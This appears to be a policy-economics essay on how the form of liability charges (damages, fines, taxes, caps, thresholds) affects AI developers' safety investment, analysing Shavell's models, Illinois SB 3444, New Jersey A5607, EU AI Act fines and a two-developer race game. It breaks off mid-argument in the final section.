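# Liability charges on AI developers: how the shape of the charge affects investment in safety

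## How liability is meant to change a developer's choices

Legal liability is a duty to pay for harm done to someone else. For a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems, a liability charge is whatever it must pay because its system caused harm or because it developed the system unsafely. The company may pay damages to victims, or a fine or tax to the state. Lawyers usually discuss these payments as compensation, while economists have mostly treated them as a way to prevent harm. For example, a driver who expects to pay for injuring a cyclist will slow down. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner began this line of work in the 1960s and early 1970s, with cars and factories in mind.

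The same reasoning now extends to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, covers these companies without any new statute. A developer whose carelessness leads to physical injury or property damage may already owe damages, although courts had decided few if any cases about general-purpose models when the paper was written. Whether the prospect of paying damages changes what a developer spends on safety depends on fairly simple arithmetic.

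### Costs that fall on other people

A developer deciding how long to test a model before release bears the full cost of testing, including salaries, computing time and weeks of delay. If the model later helps a criminal empty bank accounts, the account holders lose the money. Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality. A developer that considers only its own finances will stop testing too early, when another week would still prevent more harm than it costs.

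The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a market failure in which private firms have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where victims suffer psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product. Competition worsens the problem because a firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

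*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a theoretical model of an economy full of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. In the model, running an agent gets cheaper every year while checking its work takes scarce human time, so a firm gains by deploying unchecked agents and leaves part of the risk with everyone else. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that human time will continue to limit checking. AI checkers might ease that limit, but Catalini and colleagues argue that they would share the blind spots of the systems they check.

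A developer free of liability may still spend money on safety. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that sellers take proper care without liability if the victims are their own customers and those customers know how risky each seller is. A restaurant known for food poisoning, for example, loses diners. This incentive disappears if diners know only the average risk of restaurants, because a careful restaurant can then charge no more than a careless one. It is also absent when the victims are not customers. AI developers seem closer to these last two cases. Bengio and colleagues report that developers keep much of their knowledge about training data and internal tests private, so a customer can hardly compare the risks of two models. The victim of a scam or cyberattack carried out with a model may also never have bought anything from its developer.

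### Shavell's accident model

The standard account of how a charge corrects this is the accident model that Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, sets out. An injurer, meaning the party whose activity may cause harm, chooses a level of care: how safely it acts, which the model measures by spending on precautions, *x*. An accident follows with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as spending rises, and does harm *h*. Society's total expected cost is

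*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*,

and the best level of care is the one that makes this sum smallest. That is usually not the level at which accidents are rarest, because past some point another dollar of precaution saves less than a dollar of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If damages equal the harm, the injurer's expected cost is also *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, so minimizing its own cost leads it to choose the level of care that is best for society as a whole.

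Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires, a standard that lawyers call due care.

Shavell illustrates the model with a table of three levels of care. The figures below are invented, but follow his pattern at the scale of a company. An accident would cost $100m, and the developer can spend nothing, $2m or $5m on precautions.

| Spending on precautions | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost (also the developer's cost under strict liability) | Developer's cost with no liability | Developer's cost under negligence, due care at $2m |
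|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10m | $10m | $0 | $10m |
| $2m | 6% | $6m | $8m | $2m | $2m |
| $5m | 4% | $4m | $9m | $5m | $5m |

The first $2m spent on safety is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by $4m, but spending another $3m would reduce it by only $2m more. With no liability, the developer spends nothing, because that row has the lowest cost in the column. With strict liability and full damages, it spends $2m. It also spends $2m under negligence, because at that level it owes nothing when the accident happens, and the victims bear the remaining $6m of expected harm.

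So the two rules lead to the same precautions here, but a court needs more information to apply negligence. A judge has to measure the harm under strict liability, and under negligence must also learn what the developer did, what each precaution costs and how well it works.

This result depends on several strong assumptions. The injurer is risk-neutral, so it treats a 10% chance of losing $100m the same as a certain loss of $10m, and it can pay in full. Victims can do nothing to avoid the accident, courts make no mistakes, and lawsuits are free. The last assumption is far from true. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) cites estimates that the liability system spends at least a dollar on legal and administrative costs for every dollar that victims receive.

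### Damages below and above the harm

Suppose strict liability applies but victims recover only a fraction *r* of what they lose. In millions of dollars, the developer now expects to pay 10*r* if it takes no precautions, 2 + 6*r* if it spends $2m on them, and 5 + 4*r* if it spends $5m. Spending $2m is better than spending nothing only if *r* is above 0.5. At *r* = 0.4, spending $2m would save only $1.6m in expected damages, so the developer spends nothing.

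If a court instead multiplies the damages by more than 1.5, the $5m programme becomes the developer's cheapest option. The developer then spends an extra $3m to prevent $2m of harm, which is too much precaution from society's point of view, even if the victims would welcome it.

The result is the same between 0.5 and 1.5 only because the example has three rows. A firm that can vary its spending smoothly spends until the last dollar reduces its expected damages by one dollar. It therefore takes too little care when damages are less than the harm and too much when they are more, as Shavell shows for strict liability.

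The general lesson is about differences. A developer takes a precaution when

cost of the precaution < expected charge without it − expected charge with it.

The size of the charge alone does not affect how much a developer spends on safety. If the state levied $50m on every developer, careful or careless, every row of the table would rise by $50m, and without damages the $0 row would still be the cheapest. The levy might drive some developers out of business, but it would not make the others safer. Under negligence, a smaller charge can be enough to change the developer's choice, because meeting the standard cuts the expected charge from 10*r* to zero. A recovery fraction just above 0.2 makes the developer spend $2m, where strict liability needed more than 0.5. Shavell shows more generally that if courts apply a negligence rule without error, damages can fall somewhat short of the harm and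 still produce due care, and damages above the harm add nothing. If courts do make errors, injurers may overspend on care to avoid being found negligent.

A developer responds to the charge it expects, which depends on how likely its managers think an accident is. Managers who think an accident is 40% as likely as it really is will respond to full damages as if *r* were 0.4, and in the example they spend nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues have a similar worry, that the companies that deploy most eagerly under a liability regime may be the ones that judge their models safest, whether or not that judgment is sound. Raising damages would help only if someone knew how optimistic the managers were. Van der Merwe and colleagues would add rules that require every company to take certain precautions, whatever it believes about its own risk.

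### How much a developer deploys

Care is how safely someone acts, such as how attentively they drive, and activity level is how much they do, such as how many miles they drive. The distinction comes from Shavell's 1980 article, and it matters because even perfect care seldom removes all risk. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent to activity level is the number of models it releases and how widely people use them.

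Shavell gives a numerical example in which each round of an activity costs 3 in due care and still leaves 10 in expected harm. The first round is worth 40 to the injurer, the second 20, the third 9 and the fourth 2. Society does best if the injurer stops after two rounds, because the third is worth less than its total cost of 13. Under strict liability, the injurer bears that full cost and stops after two. Under negligence, it takes due care and owes nothing for the remaining harm, so it goes on to a third round, which is worth 9 and costs it only 3. With no liability, it takes no care and goes on to the fourth.

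Similarly, in the $100m example, a release that would earn the developer $5m before safety costs is worth making under negligence, where it costs the developer $2m, but not under strict liability, where it costs $8m in expectation. In a competitive market, strict liability makes the expected harm part of the product's cost, which raises the price, so buyers buy less of it. How far this favors one rule over the other for frontier developers is a large, separate question.

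AI development benefits many people who pay the developer nothing. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a developer who bears all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit may drop releases that society would want, and that this danger is greater under strict liability than under negligence. This is a sound objection to charging for all of the harm, and it applies most strongly to the developer's level of activity. But it supports paying developers for those benefits in some other way at least as well as it supports leaving victims uncompensated, and it gives no reason to skip a precaution that saves more than it costs.

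### Damages, fines and taxes

The charges differ in what triggers them, and so in what the state has to know.

A court sets damages after an accident by measuring the loss. Victims bring the case, and they often know more than any official about what they suffered.

A developer owes a fine for conduct when it breaks a rule, whether or not anyone is harmed. The regulator must therefore decide in advance which precautions are worth requiring, then find out which developers omitted them. Fines can also make up for weak damages. If victims in the example recover 30% of their losses, the $2m programme saves the developer $1.2m, which is $0.8m less than it costs. An expected fine of more than $0.8m for omitting the programme makes it worth the cost. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $8m.

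A developer pays a tax on expected harm whether or not an accident happens. In the example, the tax would be $10m, $6m or $4m, depending on the precautions. To a risk-neutral developer, a certain $6m charge is the same as a 6% chance of losing $100m, and a company too small to pay $100m may still be able to pay $6m. But the state must estimate the probability of an accident, which a court never needs to know, and must lower the tax when the developer takes more care. Otherwise the tax becomes a flat levy and affects only how much the developer deploys. The probability is hard to estimate for AI. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release do not reliably show how a system will behave in use.

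### Why the expected charge may fall short

For AI developers there are several reasons to think that *r* sits below one, perhaps far below.

Developers may escape liability when harm is spread over many people. A victim sues when the loss exceeds the cost of suing, so a system that takes $200 from each of a million people may do $200m of damage and face few individual suits. The cause of a loss can also be hard to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a victim whose bank login a criminal steals with the help of an AI system. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even if she suspects the right cause, she has to connect the developer's decision to the model's behaviour and that behaviour to her loss. Bengio and colleagues add that outsiders lack full information about how companies manage risk, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application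 builders, deployers and users.

When it is unclear which developer caused a harm, the usual legal test for causation can leave all of them paying nothing. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause, and Shavell observes that an injurer who expects the probability that it was the cause to stay below 50% has no motive to reduce risk. If three similar models are equally likely to have written a fraudulent message, none of their developers pays. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, which can restore the incentive to reduce risk if the court gets the probabilities right.

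Very large harms are also difficult to cover through liability, because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and judges sometimes limit liability they regard as enormous or indeterminate. Some harms, such as election interference, cause few of the injuries or property losses that tort law compensates.

In theory, higher damages can correct the incentives of injurers who sometimes escape detection or suit. Shavell shows that if an injurer pays in only a fraction *q* of the cases in which it should, damages of 1/*q* times the harm make its expected payment equal the harm. A developer that pays in one case out of four should therefore pay four times the harm in that case. But the multiplier has to match the kind of harm. If the same factor of four were applied to a conspicuous accident, for which victims would have recovered in full anyway, the developer in the example would spend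 $5m when $2m was the right amount. If the harm exceeds the company's assets, the multiplier doesn't increase the amount that anyone can collect.

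## The shape of a liability schedule

A multiplier of four quadruples the charge for every accident. Legislators can also make the charge grow faster or slower than the harm, cap it, or apply it only when the harm reaches a certain size. Two laws that raise the same amount on average can therefore give a developer reason to prevent different kinds of accidents.

A liability schedule is the rule that sets the size of the charge. Let *h* be the harm an accident causes and *L*(*h*) the charge for it. Under full compensation, *L*(*h*) = *h*. Other charges, such as a tax per user or a fine that takes a share of sales, depend on the size of the business. Let *q* be the deployment scale, meaning how widely people use the system, and *T*(*q*) the charge at that scale. The two kinds of charge need separate treatment because a developer largely chooses its scale, while the size of an accident is partly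 luck.

### Two accidents with the same expected cost

Under a linear schedule, the charge grows in proportion to harm, so an accident twice as large costs the developer twice as much. Under a convex schedule it costs more than twice as much, and under a concave one, less. A capped schedule rises with harm up to a maximum. A stepped schedule jumps at a threshold, and the charge may apply only above it, as in a law that covers only catastrophes, or only below it, as in a law that shields developers from the largest claims.

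To compare these forms, suppose a developer faces two risks (the figures are invented). One accident would do $10m of harm and has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year. The other would do $10bn of harm and has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each has an expected cost of $1m a year, so halving either risk is worth $0.5m a year to society. Halving a risk saves the developer half of its expected charge for that risk, ½*pL*(*h*), where *p* is the yearly probability. If the developer is risk-neutral, that saving is the most it will pay for the precaution.

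| Schedule | Charge for the $10m accident | Charge for the $10bn accident | Most the developer pays to halve the small risk | Most it pays to halve the large risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, *L*(*h*) = *h* | $10m | $10bn | $0.5m | $0.5m |
| Convex, exponent 1.5, equal to the harm at $10m | $10m | $316bn | $0.5m | $15.8m |
| Concave, exponent 0.5, equal to the harm at $10m | $10m | $316m | $0.5m | $0.016m |
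| Capped at $1bn | $10m | $1bn | $0.5m | $0.05m |
| Charged only from $1bn up | $0 | $10bn | $0 | $0.5m |
| Shielded from $1bn up | $10m | $0 | $0.5m | $0 |

Suppose each precaution costs $0.3m a year. Under the linear schedule, the developer buys both, as it should. Under the concave schedule, the cap, or the shield, it buys only the precaution against the small accident. If the charge starts at $1bn, the developer guards against the catastrophe and ignores the routine accident. This is a defect only if no other law covers routine accidents, because charges under different laws add up. If ordinary damages already equal the harm and a catastrophe statute charges the same again from $1bn upward, halving the small risk is worth $0.5m to the developer and halving the large one is worth $1m.

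The convex schedule would lead the developer to spend up to $15.8m to avoid $0.5m of expected harm. That would be wasteful if courts could measure all the harm, but they may not be able to. A court counts injuries and lost property. An accident that does $10bn of countable harm might also close hospitals or scare people away from online banking, and this uncounted harm may well grow faster than the countable harm. A charge that is convex in countable harm could then be roughly linear in total harm. But an exponent of 1.5 would be right only if the $10bn accident did $316bn of harm in total. I doubt anyone could defend that number. Few companies could pay it either, and a company's assets limit what it can pay under any schedule.

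The point at which the charge equals the harm matters as much as the exponent. The convex schedule in the table matches the harm at $10m and exceeds it above that. If a legislature kept the exponent of 1.5 but matched the harm at $10bn, the developer would pay $10bn for the large accident and about $0.3m for the small one. Halving the large risk would be worth $0.5m and halving the small one about $0.016m. The schedule would then undercharge for ordinary accidents instead of overcharging for catastrophes, so describing a law as convex is incomplete without saying where the charge equals the harm.

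The shape of the schedule also matters when a developer can't tell how bad an accident will be. An accident that is sure to do $1bn of harm has the same expected harm as one that is equally likely to do none or $2bn. Under the convex schedule in the table, the first costs the developer $10bn and the second costs $14.1bn on average. Under the $1bn cap, the first costs $1bn and the second costs $0.5bn on average. So a cap rewards designs that usually fail harmlessly but occasionally fail very badly, which is a bad incentive for a technology that could have rare but extremely harmful accidents.

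*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses game theory to study a model provider and the firms that build on its model. When the paper adds liability, it keeps safety-related costs linear. This simplifies the mathematics, but the results may not hold for a charge with a cap or a step.

### Limiting an accident that has already begun

The table covers precautions that make an accident less likely. A developer can also reduce the harm an accident causes, for example by shutting a model off quickly. It then saves the difference in charges, *L*(larger harm) − *L*(smaller harm).

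Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's AI agents are corrupting payment records at several banks. If the company shuts the agents off now, it loses $50m in revenue and the harm stops at $2bn. If it waits for a less disruptive fix, the harm reaches $10bn. Under a linear schedule, the shutdown saves the company $8bn in damages. With a cap of $1bn, the company owes $1bn either way, so damages give it no reason to forgo the $50m, though concern for its reputation may.

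Marginal deterrence is economists' term for the incentive to do less harm when some harm is already certain. A thief who will hang for stealing a lamb has no reason not to steal a sheep instead. A liability schedule with a flat maximum creates the same problem, because further harm adds nothing to the charge once it reaches the maximum. Stepped schedules have this problem between the steps, because an accident just above one threshold incurs the same charge as an accident just below the next.

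A legislature that wants to limit a company's exposure can avoid this by letting the charge keep rising slowly. If the developer pays all of the first $1bn and 10% of everything above it, it pays $1.9bn for the $10bn accident and $1.1bn for the $2bn accident. Shutting the agents off then saves it $0.8bn, which easily justifies the $50m cost. But halving the probability of the $10bn accident in the table would be worth only $0.095m a year. The 10% rate encourages containment much more than prevention, because once the accident has started it is no longer a 1 in 10,000 chance.

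### Charges that grow with deployment

A tax of $1 per user on every developer, careful or careless, only discourages use. If the state waives the tax for any developer whose model passes an outside safety test, developers have a reason to prepare for the test. The waiver saves a developer more money the more users it has, but much of the cost of testing stays the same, since a developer can test a model once for all of them. A large developer therefore has a stronger incentive to prepare than a small one, even when the charge is linear in the number of users.

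Expected harm may itself grow faster than deployment. If one hospital's computers fail, nearby hospitals can take some of its patients, but not if they all rely on the same model and the same flaw stops them all. Criminals also gain more from finding a weakness in a system that everyone uses. Suppose that, for reasons like these, expected harm is *aq*², where *q* is deployment and *a* is a constant. A developer that pays full compensation then expects to pay *aq*². This expected payment is convex in deployment even though damages are linear in harm and the law has no special rule for large developers.

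If the harm is only proportional to scale, setting *T*(*q*) = *tq*² charges large developers too much for each added unit and small developers too little. Suppose each unit of deployment does $1m of expected harm, and the state chooses *t* = $0.1m so that the total charge equals the total harm at 10 units, though at no other size. The tenth unit then adds $1m to the harm and $1.9m to the charge, so the developer stops growing too early. A developer with a single unit pays $0.1m for $1m of harm, so it has too little reason to hold back.

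I can see two good reasons to make a charge on scale convex by design. First, a tax that the state collects before any accident has to match expected harm at each scale, because no court will measure the harm later, so the tax should be convex if the harm is. Second, a growing share of the harm may escape the charge as deployment grows, for instance because accidents become too large for the company to pay for. If neither reason applies, the legislature may be charging twice for the same danger. For example, if the harm of an accident grows with the square of scale and damages grow with harm to the power 1.5, the expected payment grows with the cube of scale, so doubling the deployment multiplies it by eight.

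In models of competition between developers, *q* is usually a share of the market. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models two developers that share a market in proportion to their speed. One that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast as a careful rival and takes *s*/(*s* + 1) of the market, which is three quarters if *s* is 3. A charge on the unsafe developer's share therefore rises as skipping precautions wins it more of the market. Whether the charge changes its strategy also depends on how its rivals respond.

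Comparing charges based on market share can mislead, because the square of a share below 1 is smaller than the share itself. With the same *t*, a convex charge *tq*² is therefore lower than a linear charge *tq* for every developer that doesn't have the whole market. At three quarters of the market, the linear charge is 0.75*t* and the quadratic charge is about 0.56*t*.

### Splitting a deployment and staying below a step

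With a convex charge, *T* = *tq*², the charge is 100*t* for one deployment of 10 units but 10*t* in total for ten deployments of 1 unit. A developer could therefore cut its bill by nine tenths by spreading one model over ten subsidiaries. With a concave charge, *T* = *t*√*q*, the charge is about 3.2*t* for the single deployment and still 10*t* for the ten separate ones, so small developers have a reason to merge or to sell through a large one. A charge proportional to scale gives developers no reason to split or combine.

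Splitting sometimes reduces the harm as well as the charge, so it isn't always an evasion. If wide deployment is dangerous because one flaw can stop every hospital at once, ten subsidiaries that run the same model are as dangerous together as one company, and the law should base the charge on their combined users. If the ten units are different models from independent developers, they will probably fail at different times, so the harm is smaller and the lower total charge is about right. Adding up deployments by model would distinguish these cases better than adding them up by company, although someone would have to decide how much retraining turns one model into another.

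A step in the schedule gives a developer a reason to stay just below it. Suppose a law charges $20m a year once a product has 1m users, and each user brings in $10 of profit a year. Just below the threshold, the developer makes about $10m. At 1m users it loses $10m after the charge, and it doesn't make $10m again until it has 3m users. A developer that expects between 1m and 3m users is better off turning customers away or sending them to a second product with a new name. If the law instead charges $5 for each user beyond the first million, each of those users still adds $5 of profit, so the developer has no reason to stay below the threshold. Income tax brackets similarly apply the higher rate only to income above the threshold.

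Thresholds of harm are harder to aim for, because developers can't control exactly how much damage an accident does. They can still dispute the estimate afterward. If a law charged developers for all the damage, but only when the total reached $1bn, a company whose accident did $1.05bn of damage would save $1.05bn by getting the estimate reduced by just over $50m. That saving would justify spending heavily on lawyers and accountants.

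US frontier AI bills have many such thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all current US bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds of about 50 to 100 deaths and $1bn in damage. The EU also counts disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and environmental harm. Most duties in the US bills concern safety plans, risk assessments and reports, so the threshold mainly determines which disasters a developer has to plan for, although in one Illinois bill it would determine what the developer owes.

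### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would free frontier developers from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1bn of property damage, that the developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm must come either from someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

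A developer loses the shield if it causes the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its risk assessments at release. A developer with a similar protocol can qualify more easily by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency test its models. The publication conditions do not apply if the developer foresees no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

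A developer that meets the conditions pays ordinary damages for accidents up to the threshold and nothing for larger ones. The last row of the table shows this schedule, provided the $10bn accident happens by one of the two routes. A billion-dollar failure that involved neither a weapon nor anything like a crime would stay under ordinary law.

The drop is odder than a cap because a developer can owe more after a smaller accident. Suppose a developer faces a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1.5bn accident, and a faster shut-off system would limit the damage to $800m. (These figures are invented too.) The system would reduce expected harm by $0.7m a year. But the developer would owe nothing for the larger accident and $800m for the smaller one if it was at fault, so the system would add $0.8m a year to its expected damages, on top of the cost of building it. I don't expect many companies to reason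 this coldly, and a court might well find one that did reckless, in which case it would lose the shield. But the bill at least removes the financial reason to build the system. It would also lead to strange trials in which the developer tried to prove that an accident seriously injured 100 people and the victims argued that it injured fewer.

The model threshold also creates an unusual incentive. The bill covers models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100m in computing costs to train. A law that burdens frontier models gives developers a reason to stay below such a threshold, but this bill gives a developer whose model would cost $95m to train a reason to spend another $6m to gain the shield.

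A defender of the bill can fairly reply that the shield rewards precautions. A developer that ignores the conditions remains liable for the $10bn accident, which in the example costs it up to $1m a year in expectation, so it would pay up to that amount to qualify. Negligence rules work through the same kind of jump in liability. But under the bill the developer sets the standard itself. It writes its own protocol, chooses its own risk thresholds and judges whether its own mitigations work. After it qualifies, another dollar spent on preventing a critical harm saves it nothing in damages unless the omission would be reckless. The two routes through EU rules and federal testing are better in this respect, because outsiders have some say over the requirements or can at least examine the models.

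Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI testified for the bill and warned against a patchwork of state rules that adds friction without much safety, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026). A company spokesperson said the approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also told CBS News (*Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*) that it wanted a consistent framework with penalties for noncompliance like those in California and New York. These are decent arguments for common safety requirements, but they don't justify exempting a developer that meets them from liability when its carelessness kills 100 people. OpenAI's rival Anthropic opposed the bill, calling the shield a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", and supported another bill that would require independent audits.

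The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, seemed to agree that the shield went too far. In April 2026 he told Politico that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to be in the final version, according to PPC Land. The legislature's record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote, and the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on May 22, 2026. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, still listed it in committee in July. That month Governor JB Pritzker signed a different law, which adds reporting requirements for large AI developers, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

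### New Jersey A5607

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 combines two schedules. The first would make a chatbot provider strictly liable for any injury to a user from the use of its chatbot. This schedule is roughly linear, with no threshold and no cap. The National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* notes that current state law requires a victim to prove a product defect, and that the bill leaves unclear whether victims would still have to do so.

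The second schedule covers breaches of the bill's rules on privacy and operation, such as its limits on using chat logs for advertising and its requirement that developers assess risks monthly. Each violation would carry a civil penalty of $5,000. Users harmed by a violation could also sue for their actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The damages for one violation are *L*(*h*) = max(*h*, $5,000), which is flat for losses up to $5,000 and linear above that.

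The minimum makes sense for losses too small to sue over. Suppose a provider misuses chat logs in a way that costs each of 1m users $20, and each user's case counts as one violation. Without a minimum, the provider might cause $20m of harm and pay nothing. If users can recover $5,000 plus legal fees, some will sue. If 1 in 250 does, the provider pays $20m in damages, equal to the harm. If all 1m users recover, perhaps through a class action, it pays $5bn, and the state could ask for as much again in penalties. The right minimum depends on how many people will claim it, which a legislature can't know in advance. Landes, in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*, reports an estimate by the lawyer Scott Christie of hundreds of thousands and perhaps millions of dollars per lawsuit.

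The size of the charge then depends on how the courts count violations. If a provider misuses every user's data, the number of violations probably grows with the number of users, so the charge is roughly linear in deployment. A missed monthly risk assessment might count as one violation, however many people use the chatbot. A provider that never did one would then owe $60,000 a year in civil penalties. That would matter to a small shop with a chatbot on its website, which the bill's definition of a provider is broad enough to include. For a frontier developer, it is less than the cost of doing the assessments properly, and the better reason to do them would be strict liability for the injuries they might prevent.

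Another New Jersey bill, A5090, sets a higher penalty of $20,000 per violation for generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, with a defense for companies that made reasonable efforts (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A careful company could therefore avoid the penalty altogether, whereas under A5607 it still pays for injuries that happen despite its care.

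A5607 would give a developer good reason to worry about the many small accidents that happen to its own users. It would do much less about the $10bn accident, because the bill's strict liability covers only users, and most of the victims would probably never have used the chatbot. The bill is also not yet law. EPIC, the privacy organization that helped write the model bill it is based on, reported its approval by an Assembly committee on October 19, 2026. Giella found that, as of November 17, it was still before the Assembly Appropriations Committee and still faced votes in both chambers and a decision by the governor.

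### The EU AI Act's fines

*Article 101* of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (total sales) or €15m, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine providers that break the rules intentionally or negligently, or that fail to comply with a request, such as one for documents, even if no one has been harmed. It has had this power since August 2026, a year after most of the Act's other penalties began to apply.

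Those other penalties have three levels, as Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) and Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, both guides by law firms, set out:

| Breach | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|
| Prohibited AI practices | 7% of turnover or €35m, whichever is higher |
| Most other obligations | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Incorrect information to authorities | 1% of turnover or €7.5m, whichever is higher |

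Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts at each level. The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu extends this to somewhat larger firms for some of the fines.

For a general-purpose model provider, the maximum fine is €15m for turnover up to €500m and 3% of total turnover beyond that. A company with €20bn in turnover could be fined up to €600m. Splitting a company into smaller ones doesn't lower the combined maximum, because the maximum is proportional to turnover for large companies and never falls below €15m for small ones. One company with a turnover of €4bn faces at most €120m, while ten separate companies with €400m each face up to €15m each, or €150m in total.

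However, turnover is a rough measure of deployment scale. A conglomerate that earns nearly all its money from phones or advertising faces a maximum based on its total sales, even if few people use its AI model. A young developer may give a powerful model to hundreds of millions of people for free and have little turnover.

A fixed percentage also deters only up to a point. Three percent of a year's sales is about eleven days' worth. If releasing a model early, without the required risk work, earns a company extra profit equal to more than eleven days of sales, the company gains even after paying the maximum fine. This holds for any company with annual sales above €500m, because the fine grows in proportion to sales. If the company thinks it has an even chance of getting caught, extra profit equal to five or six days of sales is enough. The calculation leaves out damages, lost customers and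 the Commission's other powers, any of which could matter more than the fine.

Since the percentages are maximums, the Commission can charge less for a minor breach than for a serious one, which preserves some marginal deterrence below the ceiling but not at it. Suppose an honest answer to the Commission would reveal a breach that deserves the full 3%. If the Commission can fine the company another 3% for a false answer, lying lowers its expected fine only when the chance of discovery is below one half. If a single 3% ceiling covers both offenses, the lie adds nothing to the maximum fine, and a company that cares only about the fine will lie whenever it might get away with it.

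## When safe development becomes the better strategy

A company tempted to release a model early, without the required risk work, weighs the extra profit against the charge it expects. The extra profit depends on its rivals. A hasty release wins customers from careful rivals, but if the rivals are hasty too, it only keeps the company from losing customers to them. Game theory studies choices like this, in which one party's best move may depend on another's.

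### A race between two developers

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled AI development as a race over many rounds. In each round a developer chooses Safe, which costs *c*, or Unsafe, which costs nothing and lets it move *s* times as fast. The developers share a market worth *b* per round in proportion to their speed. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, by the same research group, uses a slightly simpler version with *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and, in many of its examples, *s* = 1.5. One developer then earns the following in each round:

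| | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is Safe | *b*/2 − *c* = 1.0 | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* = 0.6 |
| Developer is Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2.0 |

Unsafe earns 1.4 more than Safe in both columns. Of this, 1.0 comes from skipping the precautions. The other 0.4 is a tenth of the market, which an Unsafe developer takes from a Safe rival or avoids losing to an Unsafe one. For any values of the three quantities, the gain from choosing Unsafe is *c* + *b*(*s* − 1)/(2(*s* + 1)), whatever the rival does.

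Suppose the state now charges a developer a flat amount for every round in which it is Unsafe. If the charge is above 1.4, Safe is dominant, meaning it is the better choice against either kind of rival. This threshold and the ones in the next three subsections come from worked examples that use the payoffs of Han and colleagues, who did not calculate the thresholds themselves.

The threshold of 1.4 is higher than the cost of the precautions, which is 1. Suppose an Unsafe developer does 1.2 of expected harm to outsiders in each round. Society would gain from precautions that cost 1 and prevent 1.2 of harm. But a developer that must compensate outsiders in full pays 1.2 to keep a gain of 1.4, so it stays Unsafe. In Shavell's accident model, damages equal to the harm were enough because the injurer had no competitor. With a competitor, the developer also counts the 0.4 of the market it would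 lose, although society loses nothing when customers move from one developer to another. If customers benefit from faster development, part of the 0.4 is a gain to society, and the gap between the developer's incentive and society's is smaller.

The table also shows that two developers earn 2.0 each if both are Unsafe and 1.0 each if both are Safe. They therefore have no reason to agree to be careful unless carelessness also hurts them. Someone outside the race has to give them that reason, for example through liability.

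### A charge that grows with market share

Now suppose an Unsafe developer pays *kq*<sup>*g*</sup> per round, where *q* is its market share and *k* is what it would pay if it had the whole market. The exponent *g* sets the shape of the charge, which is flat if *g* = 0, linear if *g* = 1, and convex if *g* > 1.

An Unsafe developer has 0.6 of the market against a Safe rival and 0.5 against an Unsafe one, so with *g* = 2 it pays a charge of 0.36*k* in the first case and 0.25*k* in the second. Before the charge, it gains 1.4 from being Unsafe in both cases. Safe is therefore the better reply to a Safe rival once *k* is above 1.4/0.36 = 3.89, but to an Unsafe rival only once *k* is above 1.4/0.25 = 5.6.

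| Shape of the charge | Switching threshold for *k* against a Safe rival | Switching threshold for *k* against an Unsafe rival | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, *g* = 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Concave, *g* = 0.5 | 1.81 | 1.98 | 1.10 |
| Linear, *g* = 1 | 2.33 | 2.80 | 1.20 |
| Convex, *g* = 2 | 3.89 | 5.60 | 1.44 |

The ratio is (0.6/0.5)<sup>*g*</sup>, or 1.2<sup>*g*</sup>, so the gap between the thresholds widens as the charge becomes more convex.

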